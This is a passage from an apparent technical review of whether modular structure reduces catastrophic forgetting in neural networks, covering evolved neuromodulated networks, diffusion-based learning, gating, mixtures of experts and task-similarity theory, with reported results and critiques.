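where η is a learning rate of 0.04, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, and mᵢ is the combined signal that neuron i receives from modulatory neurons, squashed into the range from −1 to 1. Without mᵢ, this is Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

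Suppose a neuron that responds to one food has an activity of 1, and the neuron that triggers eating has an activity of 0.9. If the food is nutritious and m is 1, the connection between them strengthens by 0.036, and the organism becomes more likely to eat that food again. If the food is poisonous and m is −1, the connection weakens by the same amount. If m is 0, the connection does not change, however active the neurons are.

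Neuromodulation can therefore switch learning on or off. Ellefsen and colleagues hypothesized that evolution could use this to make a network learn with one group of neurons in summer and another in winter, so that learning in winter would not overwrite what it had learned in summer. They also hypothesized that a network would learn better in general if it kept its reward signals in a separate module from the neurons that store information about food.

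### What the connection cost changed

| Result (medians, except the last row) | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Q score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Runs with a separate learning module | 4% | 31% |

A network counted as having a separate learning module if its most modular division put the reward and punishment inputs in a different group from the food inputs. In a test on 80 new lifetimes, networks with such a module had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the rest. The advantage of the connection cost remained when the number of years, seasons and foods changed. It also remained, but was smaller, when seasons were two and four times as long.

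Forgetting was hard to measure because a network can't forget what it hasn't learned, and many of the networks without the connection cost failed to learn the foods of one or both seasons. Ellefsen and colleagues therefore compared only the best 50 runs from each group. They gave each network 50 days of winter followed by 20 days of summer, and switched learning off whenever they tested it. The networks with the cost learned the summer foods better and kept more of their winter performance while doing so.

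A second test followed networks through 80 ordinary lifetimes and checked at the end of every season whether they responded correctly to all the foods of each season. Networks evolved with a connection cost more often got both seasons right at once. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many times a network forgot a season it had learned. A difference appeared only when Ellefsen and colleagues divided that number by how much the network had learned, because the networks with the connection cost had learned more and so had more to forget.

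To test whether memory explained the gap in performance, Ellefsen and colleagues evolved new populations and reset their learned weights to random values at every change of season. Performance then reached 0.91 both with and without the connection cost. This is good evidence that the gap in the main experiment had to do with what networks carried over from one season to the next.

Both arms ended at 0.91, but performance fell by 0.03 with the cost and rose by 0.13 without it. The networks with the cost had therefore been making some use of their memories. Those without it had been doing worse than an organism with no memory at all, presumably because what they learned in one season interfered with the next. Most of the original gap of 0.16 comes from this harm, and little from useful remembering in the networks with the cost.

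Ellefsen and colleagues also ran both arms without neuromodulation, by fixing m at 1 for every neuron. Performance dropped to 0.72 with the connection cost and 0.70 without it, yet these networks were more modular than those that could gate their learning, with Q scores of 0.33 and 0.26. They learned too little to provide evidence about forgetting, but the results show that a higher Q score does not help here if the network cannot control where and when it learns. *Born to Learn*, a 2017 review of evolved networks that learn, also treats neuromodulation as a key ingredient, and reports that some networks played video games better with it than without it.

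### The pressure to remember was not enough

Both arms faced the same pressure to remember. If that pressure could produce modules by itself, the arm without the connection cost should have become modular. Instead, its networks ended with a Q score of 0.20 and more than twice as many connections as those in the other arm, and they never evolved the other arm's way of avoiding forgetting. As in the retina experiments of Clune, Mouret and Lipson, the connection cost caused the modularity.

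Forgetting might still influence which modules form once connections are scarce, much as simultaneous interference probably did in Bullinaria's simulations. The forced-forgetting runs could be used to test this, because they had the same connection cost but no reward for remembering. A lower Q score in those runs than in the ordinary ones would mean that forgetting had increased modularity beyond the effect of the connection cost. Ellefsen and colleagues used the runs to compare performance instead.

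The modules that did appear also didn't fit the theory. In nearly a third of the runs with the cost, the network separated its reward signals from its food inputs, which supports the second hypothesis, about learning in general. To protect against forgetting, a network would need one module for summer and another for winter. Velez and Clune (2017) pointed out in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* that the earlier networks had no such modules, which in their view left the main theory about modularity and forgetting untested.

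The task itself partly separated the two seasons, because summer and winter foods used different inputs and the summer inputs were inactive all winter. The learning rule multiplies each weight change by the activity of the sending neuron, so connections from inactive inputs cannot change. Whatever a network learns about summer foods in its first layer of connections is therefore preserved until the next summer, whether or not the network is modular, and forgetting can only happen in later layers. Non-overlapping inputs protected the linear unit in a similar way.

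Researchers who evolve game-playing networks call such inputs "split sensors" (Ellefsen et al., *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*). A single input that could mean either "edible" or "poisonous" is a "conflict sensor", and it makes learning harder. One version of the 2015 experiment encoded each food across all of its season's inputs, but the two seasons never shared an input. The stated justification is that the network represents a middle stage of thought, after the brain has told objects apart and before it has decided what to do about them. This is reasonable, but the result may not carry over to tasks that share inputs.

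### Modules, or just fewer connections?

A connection cost makes networks sparse as well as modular, and either property could explain the better performance. As on the retina task, some of the rise in Q may come from sparsity alone. Ellefsen and colleagues think the cost most likely produced modules, which then reduced forgetting. But they say they cannot rule out that sparsity had a direct effect, or that keeping the reward signals separate improved learning in general.

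Their own statistics suggest that having few connections mattered more than how those connections were grouped. Among the best networks from each of the 200 runs, they found that performance rose with both sparsity and modularity. Their p-values imply that performance had a correlation of about 0.54 with sparsity, but only about 0.30 with modularity. The correlation between sparsity and modularity was higher, at about 0.77. If all three figures describe the same 200 networks, holding sparsity constant leaves a slightly negative correlation of about −0.2 between modularity and performance. This rough calculation assumes linear relationships and pools the two arms.

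Sparsity could help in two ways even without modules. A network with fewer connections may have less overlap between the parts it uses in each season, and evolution has fewer weights to get right. Many of the worst networks had close to the maximum of 150 connections, which fits either explanation.

The second possibility matters because evolution can fail to find a solution that exists. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks evolved to perform five logic tasks, with a different set of neuromodulatory signals for each task. The networks did not learn during their lifetimes, and selection looked at all five tasks together, so there was nothing to forget. With the usual S-shaped response in every neuron, no run mastered all five. The networks did not get past 75% on XOR, which tests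 whether exactly one of two inputs is on, even with ten times as many generations. Gradient descent, however, reached 100% on the same architecture in every run at its better setting. Evolution also reached 100% once the neurons could switch to a wave-shaped response for XOR.

Something similar may have happened to the foraging networks without a connection cost. Perhaps modules would have helped them, but evolution could not find any among so many dense networks. In that case, the experiment is weaker evidence against a benefit from modules. This explanation would not help the idea that forgetting produces modules, though, because selection against forgetting cannot produce modules that evolution cannot find.

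### Learning signals that spread

Velez and Clune tried to produce the missing summer and winter modules. Some brain chemicals diffuse through the tissue and affect all nearby neurons, not just those at the end of a particular connection. In their networks, each neuron has a position, and two fixed sources release a learning signal, one on the far left for summer and the other on the far right for winter. When the organism eats something in summer, the left source takes the value 1 if the food was nutritious and −1 if it was poisonous, while the right source stays at 0. The signal weakens with distance and reaches only neurons within 1.5 units of its source. Since the sources are six units apart, no neuron can learn from both.

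They also changed the task so that the same eight foods appear in both seasons. Each food is described by three inputs that are either 1 or −1, and in each season one of the three determines which foods are nutritious. For example, foods with −1 on the first input might be nutritious in summer, and foods with 1 on the second input in winter. Sharing the food inputs between seasons removes one weakness of the earlier design. But each season now has its own output and its own feedback input, so the experimenters still built in some of the separation, in different places.

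Velez and Clune compared ordinary neuromodulation with diffusion, each with and without a connection cost, in 50 runs per arm. They rewarded networks for remembering in all four arms. They then tested the best network from each run in 80 new lifetimes and counted the seasons that ended with it knowing both the summer and winter foods. Since a network cannot know both before the end of its second season, its maximum score without luck was 400.

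| Median result | Ordinary neuromodulation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both seasons known, no connection cost | 84 | 395 |
| Both seasons known, connection cost | 84 | 381 |
| Share of known seasons retained from the season before | 29.6% | 91.8% |
| Final score with learning switched off | 0.75 | 1 |

Even the 84 was due to luck, because summer and winter happened to have the same rule in 14 of the 80 lifetimes. In those lifetimes, a network that had learned one season had also learned the other, and 14 lifetimes of six seasons make 84. The networks without diffusion were relearning everything twice a year, and their final score of 0.75 is what a network gets if it performs perfectly on one season and at chance on the other.

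Velez and Clune looked for modules by working backwards from each season's output. For each neuron, they tried removing every combination of incoming connections and kept the smallest set that preserved its behaviour. In the best networks, this left a separate path for each season, running from the input that mattered then to that season's output. Removing a connection from the summer path lowered only the summer score. These modules were functional as well as structural, and unlike the learning modules of 2015, they matched the tasks. Within these paths, diffusion changed the summer connections in summer and the winter connections in winter. Ordinary neuromodulation changed connections that both seasons needed.

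Velez and Clune argue that the modules themselves protect against forgetting, but local learning could instead prevent forgetting and produce the modules as a by-product. They base their argument on a few networks *without* diffusion that also had highly modular working parts and remembered well. This is the most direct evidence from evolved networks that task-specific modules reduce forgetting, but there were few such networks. In the networks with diffusion, the two explanations cannot be separated, because the position of the sources determined both where learning happened and where the modules formed.

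The results count against the claim that forgetting produces modules. Velez and Clune widened the hidden layers, gave each season its own output and lowered the learning rate, partly to help networks without diffusion evolve modules. Those networks could gate their learning and were rewarded for remembering, and half of the runs had a connection cost, but almost all of these networks still failed to evolve modules.

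The connection cost did not improve performance this time, with or without diffusion. Velez and Clune suggest that the new task was easier, so networks could do well without it. This may explain why the scores were similar, but not why neither group learned to remember. Too much else had changed to compare these networks directly with the 2015 ones.

Evolution also set up the diffusion poorly when Velez and Clune let it place and connect the diffusing neurons in preliminary experiments. The neurons ended up too close together, or received so many irrelevant signals that learning was no longer specific to a season. The modules appeared reliably only after the experimenters chose which part of the network would learn in which season.

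### Protecting weights and switching goals

Early (2019), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting When Evolving Neural Networks*, tested the pressure for fewer connections in networks that had no neuromodulation and did not learn within their lifetimes. Populations of 100 networks evolved on four control problems in turn, such as balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with 40 generations on each and without returning to earlier ones. Forgetting here occurs across a lineage rather than within an individual, because mutation and selection for the new task undo the adaptations to the old one.

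Early compared ordinary evolution with three alternatives. The first added a pressure for fewer connections every fifth generation, intended to make the networks modular. The second, "weight protection", was adapted from elastic weight consolidation. It lowers a network's fitness if its weights move away from those that solved the previous task and, less heavily, if it gains new connections. The third combined the two. The table gives average scores over 30 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, after evolution on all four tasks.

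| Selection for | First task | Fourth task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.151 | 0.992 | 0.651 |
| Performance and fewer connections | 0.130 | 0.960 | 0.647 |
| Performance and weight protection | 0.294 | 0.869 | 0.684 |
| All three | 0.415 | 0.864 | 0.734 |

The pressure for fewer connections helped only when the old weights had some protection. This agrees with the foraging experiment, where the connection cost made little difference to performance without neuromodulation. A network that solves the first task with few connections may leave more free for the next, but this doesn't help if learning the next task overwrites the old ones anyway. Early measured performance rather than modularity, so the benefit may again come from sparsity. The first two rows also had no pressure against forgetting, since selection depended only on the current task.

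Evolution could also reduce forgetting without modules. *Combating catastrophic forgetting with developmental compression* (2018) describes a learner that grows when it meets new training examples, after which evolution gradually compresses it back to its original size. This is meant to make each change disturb the learner's behaviour less, rather than to keep tasks apart. The method resisted forgetting on a simple task.

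*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) applied Kashtan and Alon's changing goals to a larger network, trained by gradient descent on 50,000 small photographs. The goal alternated between recognising aeroplanes and recognising trucks, switching after every pass through the photographs. The training also shrank every weight by 1% per pass, as a kind of connection cost. After 600 passes the network had a Q score of 0.2041, compared with 0.1865 for a network trained only on aeroplanes without the shrinking. Shrinking the weights without switching goals produced about three quarters of that increase, with a Q score of 0.1995. Each score comes from a single network, so the rest of the increase could easily be chance, although Q also tended to rise as the number of alternating goals went from two to eight.

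In another run, closer to ordinary forgetting, the network trained on trucks for 100 passes and then on aeroplanes for 600. Its Q score was 0.1933, close to that of the network trained only on aeroplanes, so a single episode of forgetting had not made it noticeably more modular.

The 2020 study measured how fast networks learned new goals, such as recognising cats, and the network with switching goals learned them faster. Despite the study's title, it did not measure whether the networks remembered old goals. The study presents its test as an extension of Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning test. But the networks had never learned to recognise cats before, so they could not have forgotten how, and the result is about transfer to new tasks.

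The study also produced modules more directly, by detecting groups during training and shrinking only the connections between them. Q rose from 0.2339 to 0.5506, and the network learned new goals faster than one with ordinary training. Shrinking a random 90% of connections on each pass had no such benefit, which seems to show that it matters which connections are weak. However, shrinking all connections helped somewhat, and shrinking a different random 90% on every pass is almost the same treatment, so some of these differences are probably noise.

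### A learned gate for 600 tasks

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, including Clune, 2020) is the closest thing to a large-scale successor. It kept the gate but dropped evolution and the connection cost. It trained two networks side by side. One classifies images of handwritten characters. The other, the gate, receives the same image and multiplies each signal entering the classifier's last layer by a number between 0 and 1. If the gate sets a neuron's signal to 0, that neuron contributes nothing to the answer, and its outgoing connections do not learn from that image.

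Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling learning alone would not be enough. An agent might store chess and cycling in separate parts of its network, so that practice at one never damages the other, and still do both badly if both parts send commands to its muscles at once. The 2015 foraging networks had this problem because their modulatory neurons controlled only learning and the networks used the same output in both seasons.

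Their training method penalized forgetting directly. A copy of the classifier trained for 20 steps on a single kind of character. The program then measured the copy's errors on that character and on 64 images drawn at random from all the training characters, and traced those errors back through the 20 steps to improve the gate and the classifier's starting weights. After 20,000 rounds, the system had to learn 600 new characters one after another, from 15 images of each, seeing every image once.

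After learning 600 characters in sequence, the gated system correctly classified 63.8% of new images of those characters. The best earlier method, which had no gate, reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer could change. The gated system reached 71% when the characters were mixed together, so learning them in sequence reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth. Part of this stability came from freezing most of the system while it learned the new characters. When the whole classifier could change, accuracy fell to 31.5%.

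The training rewarded only learning without forgetting, yet it produced very sparse activity. About 53% of the neurons in the gated layer were active before the gate acted and 5.9% afterwards. Activity under the earlier method was even sparser, at 3.9%, but that method forgot much more, so Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that sparse activity is not enough to prevent forgetting. Sparsity here means few active neurons, whereas the foraging networks had few connections. The gate also responded differently to different characters. A simple classifier using only the gate's output could identify 70.9% of characters the system had never trained on, compared with 24.3% for a gate with random weights.

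This is better evidence than the foraging experiments provide that a pressure against forgetting can shape how a network divides its work, although the designers supplied the gate and training determined only how the network used it. Training did not produce separate modules. Every neuron in the gated layer responded to at least one character, and if each image activates 5.9% of them, the average neuron helps recognise about 35 of the 600 characters.

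## When does built-in separation protect old tasks, and what does it cost?

Comparing a network that has built-in modules with an ordinary network is a more direct test of whether modules prevent forgetting than studying evolved networks. Built-in modules protect old tasks very well, provided that something sends each task to its own module, but the network loses transfer between related tasks.

### One network against two modules

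Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, on task A, then task B, then task A again. In each task, the network learns where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. Within a task, every plant's winter location is the same angle round the ring from its summer location, and this angle is the task's rule. Both seasons occur in both tasks, unlike in the foraging experiments, where each season was a separate task. Task B has six new plants, and its rule is identical to A's ("Same"), 30° away from it ("Near") or 180° away ("Far"). On the return to task A, the networks trained only on summer locations, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using.

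Korte and colleagues trained two network designs on 305 schedules, each at five scales of starting weights from 0.001 to 2 times the usual size, for a total of about 3,050 networks. One design had a single group of 50 neurons. The other had two unconnected modules of 25 neurons each, one for A's plants and one for B's, which fed the same output layer.

The scale of the starting weights changes how a network learns. When they are large, the random connections already give each input its own pattern of activity, so the network can learn the task through small adjustments that leave those patterns largely unchanged. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Small starting weights lead to the rich regime, in which training has to build the patterns, and they end up varying along only a few dimensions.

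Every kind of network learned both tasks almost perfectly. In the lazy regime, the two designs retained task A about equally well. In the rich regime, the single network lost accuracy on task A, most of all in the Far condition, and its winter answers shifted towards B's rule. The modular network retained task A at every scale and in every condition. Greater capacity cannot explain the modular network's advantage, because it had only 1,850 input and recurrent weights, while the single network had 3,100.

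The modular network did not have to learn which module to use, because the task's identity determined it. While the network trained on task B, task A's module received an input of zero. Its neurons had no bias terms and started every trial at zero, so they stayed silent. As in the foraging experiments, connections from silent inputs and neurons could not change, which protected every weight inside A's module and every weight leading from it to the output. Of the parameters that task A relied on, only the output layer's four biases could change.

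The two modules are very nearly independent systems because they have only four numbers in common, though Korte and colleagues argue that the shared output layer keeps them from being independent. The modules' resistance to forgetting follows from how the experimenters built them. The single network's result is more informative because it shows when an ordinary network needs this protection.

Further tests confirmed the importance of routing, and in this experiment sending each task to the right module mattered more than isolating the modules from each other. When both modules received the full input, modularity helped less, even though the modules remained unconnected. With routing, the benefit survived when half of all possible connections between the modules were present. For two equal modules with a fraction p of those connections, Béna and Goodman give the formula Q = (1 − p) / (2(1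 + p)), so a network with half of them has a Q score of only about 0.17.

Korte and colleagues also report that in the rich regime, the modular network's directions of activity for two tasks overlapped when the rules were identical and grew more separate as the rules became more different. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because if each task activates only its own module, the two tasks use different neurons and their directions should be at right angles in every condition. The main text and the appendix also differ on which angle the researchers measured, so this finding deserves little weight.

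### What an ordinary network carries over

The plant task comes from Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. They gave it to 305 people and to a matching set of simple two-layer networks with small starting weights. When the networks returned to task A in the Near condition, they applied B's rule throughout. In the Far condition, they went back to A's rule without interference. People showed a milder version of the same pattern, misapplying B's rule more often in the Near condition than in the Far condition.

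The networks' hidden activity may explain why a bigger change of rule does less harm. Holton and colleagues found that for Same and Near tasks, the networks represented B's plants along the same directions of hidden activity as A's. For Far tasks, the networks used new directions at right angles to the old ones, which is a form of implicit modularity.

A rule change of 180° is a special case, however. The correct output for a plant consists of four numbers, the cosine and sine of its summer location and the same for winter. Take one plant from each task, and let their summer locations differ by an angle x and the two rules by an angle d. The dot product of the two correct outputs is

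cos x + cos(x + d)

When d is 180°, the two terms cancel for every pair of plants, so the tasks' outputs are at right angles, much like the non-overlapping inputs of the linear unit. The Far tasks therefore have opposite winter answers but use different output directions. When d is 30°, the terms mostly reinforce each other. The experiment did not include a change of 90°, which would have left a partial overlap.

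This makes it surprising that Korte and colleagues' single network lost the most accuracy in the Far condition. Part of the reason is that their accuracy score falls in proportion to the error, from 1 at 0° to 0 at 180°, so a network that has switched entirely to B's rule loses only 0.17 in the Near condition but loses 1 in the Far condition. Yet their separate measure of which rule a network used also showed interference in the Far condition. Their networks were recurrent and nonlinear, while the main ones in the earlier study were neither, but it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

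The same scale gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy separation can lose on a new task. Each plant has its own input weights, but all plants share the next layer, which has learned to link summer and winter locations. Correcting a new plant's summer location therefore also moves its winter answer according to the old rule. Applying A's rule to B's plants would score 1 in the Same condition, 0.83 in the Near condition and 0 in the Far condition. A fresh module has no such link, so its winter answers are random and score 0.5 on average. Starting afresh therefore scores 0.5 lower than reusing the rule when the rules are identical and 0.33 lower when they are close, but 0.5 higher when they are opposite. Holton and colleagues' networks came close to full reuse. When they met task B, their accuracy dropped by 0.94 more in the Far condition than in the Same condition.

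Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, an earlier version of the modular study, that complete separation may remove transfer along with interference. In their later results, transfer in the modular network was low and varied little with how similar the rules were.

### Lumpers and splitters

In the Near condition, just under half of people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", used B's rule when they returned to task A. The rest, called "splitters", went back to A's rule. Networks in the rich and lazy regimes differed in much the same way.

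| Near condition | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of B's rule on return to A (0 to 1) | high | low | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Change in winter accuracy on meeting task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy during task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The lumpers learned task B more easily and were better at inferring winter locations they had not been shown. The splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations, which they could not infer from a rule. They also remembered more accurately whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (90%, against 76% for the lumpers).

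Built-in modules made so little difference in the lazy regime partly because lazy networks already kept the two tasks fairly separate. After training, the angle between the tasks' main directions of activity averaged 75° in lazy networks and 0.5° in rich ones. But lazy networks also kept the plants within each task apart, and so did poorly on the plant with no winter feedback. A module for each task avoids this problem, because all the plants in a task still share that module's weights. Holton and colleagues also simulated modular networks, replay and elastic weight consolidation, and found that the splitters resembled lazy networks most closely, because the splitters generalised poorly even within a task.

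### How forgetting depends on similarity

Three degrees of similarity are too few to show the shape of the relationship. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) used artificial tasks whose similarity they could set to any value. Each task was to imitate a "teacher", a network with fixed weights and a single hidden neuron. A "student" network with two hidden neurons, enough to keep one for each teacher, learned to imitate one teacher and then another, with separate output weights for each.

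Lee and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, which is 0 for unrelated teachers and 1 for identical ones. Forgetting was fairly low for unrelated and identical teachers and highest in between. They suggest that a student can easily use different neurons for unrelated teachers, while partly similar teachers are harder to tell apart. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) also reports interference in a network when two tasks depended on similar but not identical features.

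Sharing also hurt learning on the new task. Students whose second teacher resembled the first started faster but then stopped improving, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers learned the second task fully. A student starting from random weights would have learned it without trouble, so what the others carried over from the first task eventually held them back. Keeping similar tasks separate may therefore slow early progress but improve the final result.

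Tasks can resemble each other in two ways. Deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features of the image but need different readouts, meaning different ways of turning those features into an answer. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived formulas for both kinds of similarity. They describe a linear network with far more inputs than there are underlying variables in the task. If a is the similarity of the features and b the similarity of the readouts, each from 0 to 1, then on average

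transfer = a(2b − a)

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

Transfer is the network's score on task B before it trains on B, and retention is its score on task A after that training. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network's score, and a negative score is worse than an untrained network's.

When the readouts are identical (b = 1), retention simplifies to 1 − a²(1 − a)². Nothing is lost when the features are unrelated or identical, and the loss peaks at about 0.06 halfway between, which is a mild version of Lee and colleagues' curve. When the readouts are unrelated (b = 0), retention falls from 1 to −1 as the features become more alike, so the most damaging sequence is one in which the new task uses the same features but needs unrelated readouts.

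Hiratani then let each task use only a random fraction g of the inputs and switched off the rest. Two tasks share only a fraction g of the inputs each one uses, so a becomes g × a in both formulas. The table shows the effect for tasks with identical features.

| Readout similarity | Inputs each task uses | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | one tenth | 0.19 | 0.99 |
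| 0.5 | all | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | one tenth | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0 | all | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | one tenth | −0.01 | 0.99 |

In the first pair of rows, separation loses most of the transfer without preventing any forgetting. In the other rows, it greatly improves retention and also improves transfer. Completely separate modules have no overlap, so transfer is 0 and retention is 1 for any tasks. Transfer in an ungated network is positive only when b is more than half of a, so full separation loses useful transfer only in that case.

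Mild separation can help even when the similarity of the tasks is not known in advance. Averaged over all combinations of a and b, using three quarters of the inputs for each task raises retention from 0.72 to 0.85 and transfer from 0.17 to 0.19. Using fewer inputs than that improves retention further but reduces transfer. Hiratani softened this trade-off by first testing the network on the new task with the old task's inputs. The smaller the error on that test, the more likely the network was to keep those inputs. This recovered some of the lost transfer and reduced retention only slightly.

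In this model, restricting which weights could learn while leaving every input active did not protect the old task. When fewer weights make the same correction, each has to change more, so the effect on the old task is about the same. This fits Beaulieu and colleagues' view that a gate should control activity as well as learning.

A network can also protect old tasks without losing any transfer. Hiratani penalised changes to the network's responses to old inputs, much as gradient projection restricts them. Retention was almost perfect as long as the network had plenty of spare inputs and the two tasks' features were not nearly identical. So the loss of transfer comes from giving tasks separate neurons, and other forms of protection need not cause it. Elastic weight consolidation approximates Hiratani's penalty with a single importance value for each weight. This approximation was much less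 reliable in the linear model, but it worked nearly as well as a fuller version in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits.

The digit experiment also supported the theory's main prediction. Scrambling the pixels between tasks caused little forgetting, while changing the required outputs caused much more. Many studies of forgetting test networks with scrambled pixels, which Hiratani points out is a relatively harmless change.

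### When nothing assigns the tasks

Modules may not divide the work at all unless the experimenters decide which neurons each task will use. Béna and Goodman's two modules, for example, specialised only weakly even at high Q scores. Those networks learned everything at once, so the results concern specialisation rather than forgetting.

When each module received its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on how few connections joined the modules. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower, and appeared mainly when the modules were too small for either one to recognise both digits by itself. It also fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then helped to identify the other, and it dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to exchange signals. Modules are therefore unlikely to specialise unaided in a large network that has neurons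 to spare and whose tasks have much in common.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes a similar failure in a recurrent network with two predefined groups of neurons. The network had to remember two independent streams of information. Its neurons responded to a mixture of both streams, instead of each group handling one, unless training also penalised the information the groups shared.

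Constraining individual neurons might encourage separation more indirectly. Biological neurons generally either excite all the neurons they connect to or inhibit all of them, a regularity called Dale's principle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks that obey this principle, with each neuron's type learned during training. When these networks learned 20 tasks together, their wiring became more modular than that of ordinary networks.

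In a separate experiment, the networks learned four tasks in turn, for ten rounds. Two tasks required choosing the stronger of two signals, and two required choosing the weaker. The constrained networks forgot less than ordinary ones. In the constrained networks, gradients pointed in similar directions for tasks with the same rule and were nearly at right angles for tasks with opposite rules. Ordinary networks showed no such difference.

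Wang and colleagues suggest that modularity reduces this interference, but they did not vary modularity alone. The constrained networks also had sparser connections and trained more stably, either of which might reduce forgetting. The modules did not clearly correspond to tasks either. In the example they examined most closely, the groups of neurons corresponded to the two signals the network had to choose between. Over a whole period of training, learning one rule tended to change the weights in the opposite direction to learning the other. This looks more like pushing shared weights back and forth than keeping separate weights for each rule.

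### Learning which module to use

A mixture of experts, like the gated system Jacobs and Jordan described, learns which module should handle each input. In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) worked out when this prevents forgetting in a sequence of linear tasks. In each round, one task arrives at random from a fixed pool, and its data contains a signal that identifies the task. A router sends the data to a single expert, and only that expert trains.

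The router learns partly from a penalty on how far the chosen expert's weights move. An expert that has already learned the task barely has to change, so sending the task back to it incurs a smaller penalty. The expert's old weights therefore serve as a record of earlier learning, which ordinary training on a new task lacks. A second penalty spreads the work more evenly among the experts.

Li and colleagues proved that after an initial period of exploration, each expert specializes in one task, or a group of similar tasks if there are more tasks than experts. If every task has its own expert, no further forgetting occurs. Forgetting averaged over all rounds then falls towards zero, although the experts do not recover what they lost during exploration. The advantage over a single network is larger when the tasks are less alike, which agrees with the trade-off in Hiratani's model. Once there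 are enough experts to cover the tasks, adding more only prolongs exploration.

The router also has to stop learning at the right time. If it keeps learning, its scores for different experts gradually become almost equal, and the random noise that helped it explore begins to send tasks to the wrong experts. In simulations with six tasks and up to 20 experts, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning but fluctuated widely when it continued. Experiments with deep networks on small photographs showed the same benefits from having several experts and from stopping the router's learning.

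The proof depends on tasks recurring, which gives the router repeated chances to learn which expert should handle each one. A network trained once on task A and then once on task B doesn't have those chances. To protect A, its router would have to send B to a different expert before training on B overwrote the expert trained on A.

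## Does learning tasks in sequence make a network more modular?

If forgetting produces modules, a network should become more modular when it learns tasks in sequence than when it learns them together. Few experiments have compared the two directly. In the clearest one, ordinary sequential training produced no task-specific neurons, while training on mixed tasks produced some. In the experiments where sequential training did clearly separate the tasks, researchers had added a rule that silences neurons or protects old learning.

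### Twenty tasks at once

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks, most of them taken from experiments on animals. In the simplest task, the network receives a stimulus somewhere on a ring and responds in its direction. In the "anti" tasks it responds in the opposite direction. Other tasks involve remembering a direction, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, or judging whether two stimuli match. A separate input indicates the current task. The team mixed all the tasks at random during training.

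To find out which neurons served which tasks, the team measured how much each neuron's activity varied from one stimulus to another within a task. It then compared tasks in pairs. For tasks A and B, a neuron's *fractional task variance* is

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

The result is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A neuron with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8.

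In a typical network, the neurons formed about 15 clusters, each involved in a different subset of the tasks. The team silenced each cluster in turn to confirm its role. One specialised in the anti tasks, and another helped to compare two stimuli, whether they appeared together or one after the other. The clusters therefore matched steps that several tasks share, and such a cluster can't protect one of those tasks from another. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes the same kind of reuse. In its networks, all the tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring-shaped pattern of activity.

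Clusters did not always form. The team trained 256 networks, varying their design, their starting weights and the penalties on their weights and activity. The activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output, mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with functions whose output can grow without limit had over five clusters. About 80% of those with functions that level off had only two, the fewest that the clustering method could return. The team could not explain the difference.

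The penalty on weights had much less effect, which is surprising because connection costs reliably produced modules in evolved networks. One possible reason is that this penalty ignored distance. In the recurrent networks of *Growing Brains* (2023), a plain weight penalty did not gather related neurons into one place, but a method that also favoured short connections did. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 2019 team grouped neurons by function rather than location.

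### Protecting old tasks mixed the neurons

The 2019 team also trained networks on seven of the tasks in sequence. Some networks trained in the ordinary way. For the others, the team added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = c × Σ Ωₖ × (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θₖ is a weight, θ̃ₖ is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ωₖ is its importance, estimated from how much changes to the weight reduced the loss on earlier tasks. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The method resembles elastic weight consolidation. It helped networks remember their early tasks, but they learned the hardest tasks much more slowly.

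The team then looked at how neurons were divided between two of those hard tasks. Both tasks show two stimuli, each with a strength in two sensory modalities. In one task the network must choose the stimulus that is stronger in the first modality and ignore the second. In the other it must do the reverse. In networks without the penalty, the distribution of fractional task variances had three peaks, for neurons that served only the first task, only the second, or both. Networks that had learned all 20 tasks together divided their neurons in the same way, and silencing the neurons that served only one task made the network fail at that task. In networks with the penalty, most neurons served both tasks, and only small groups served just one.

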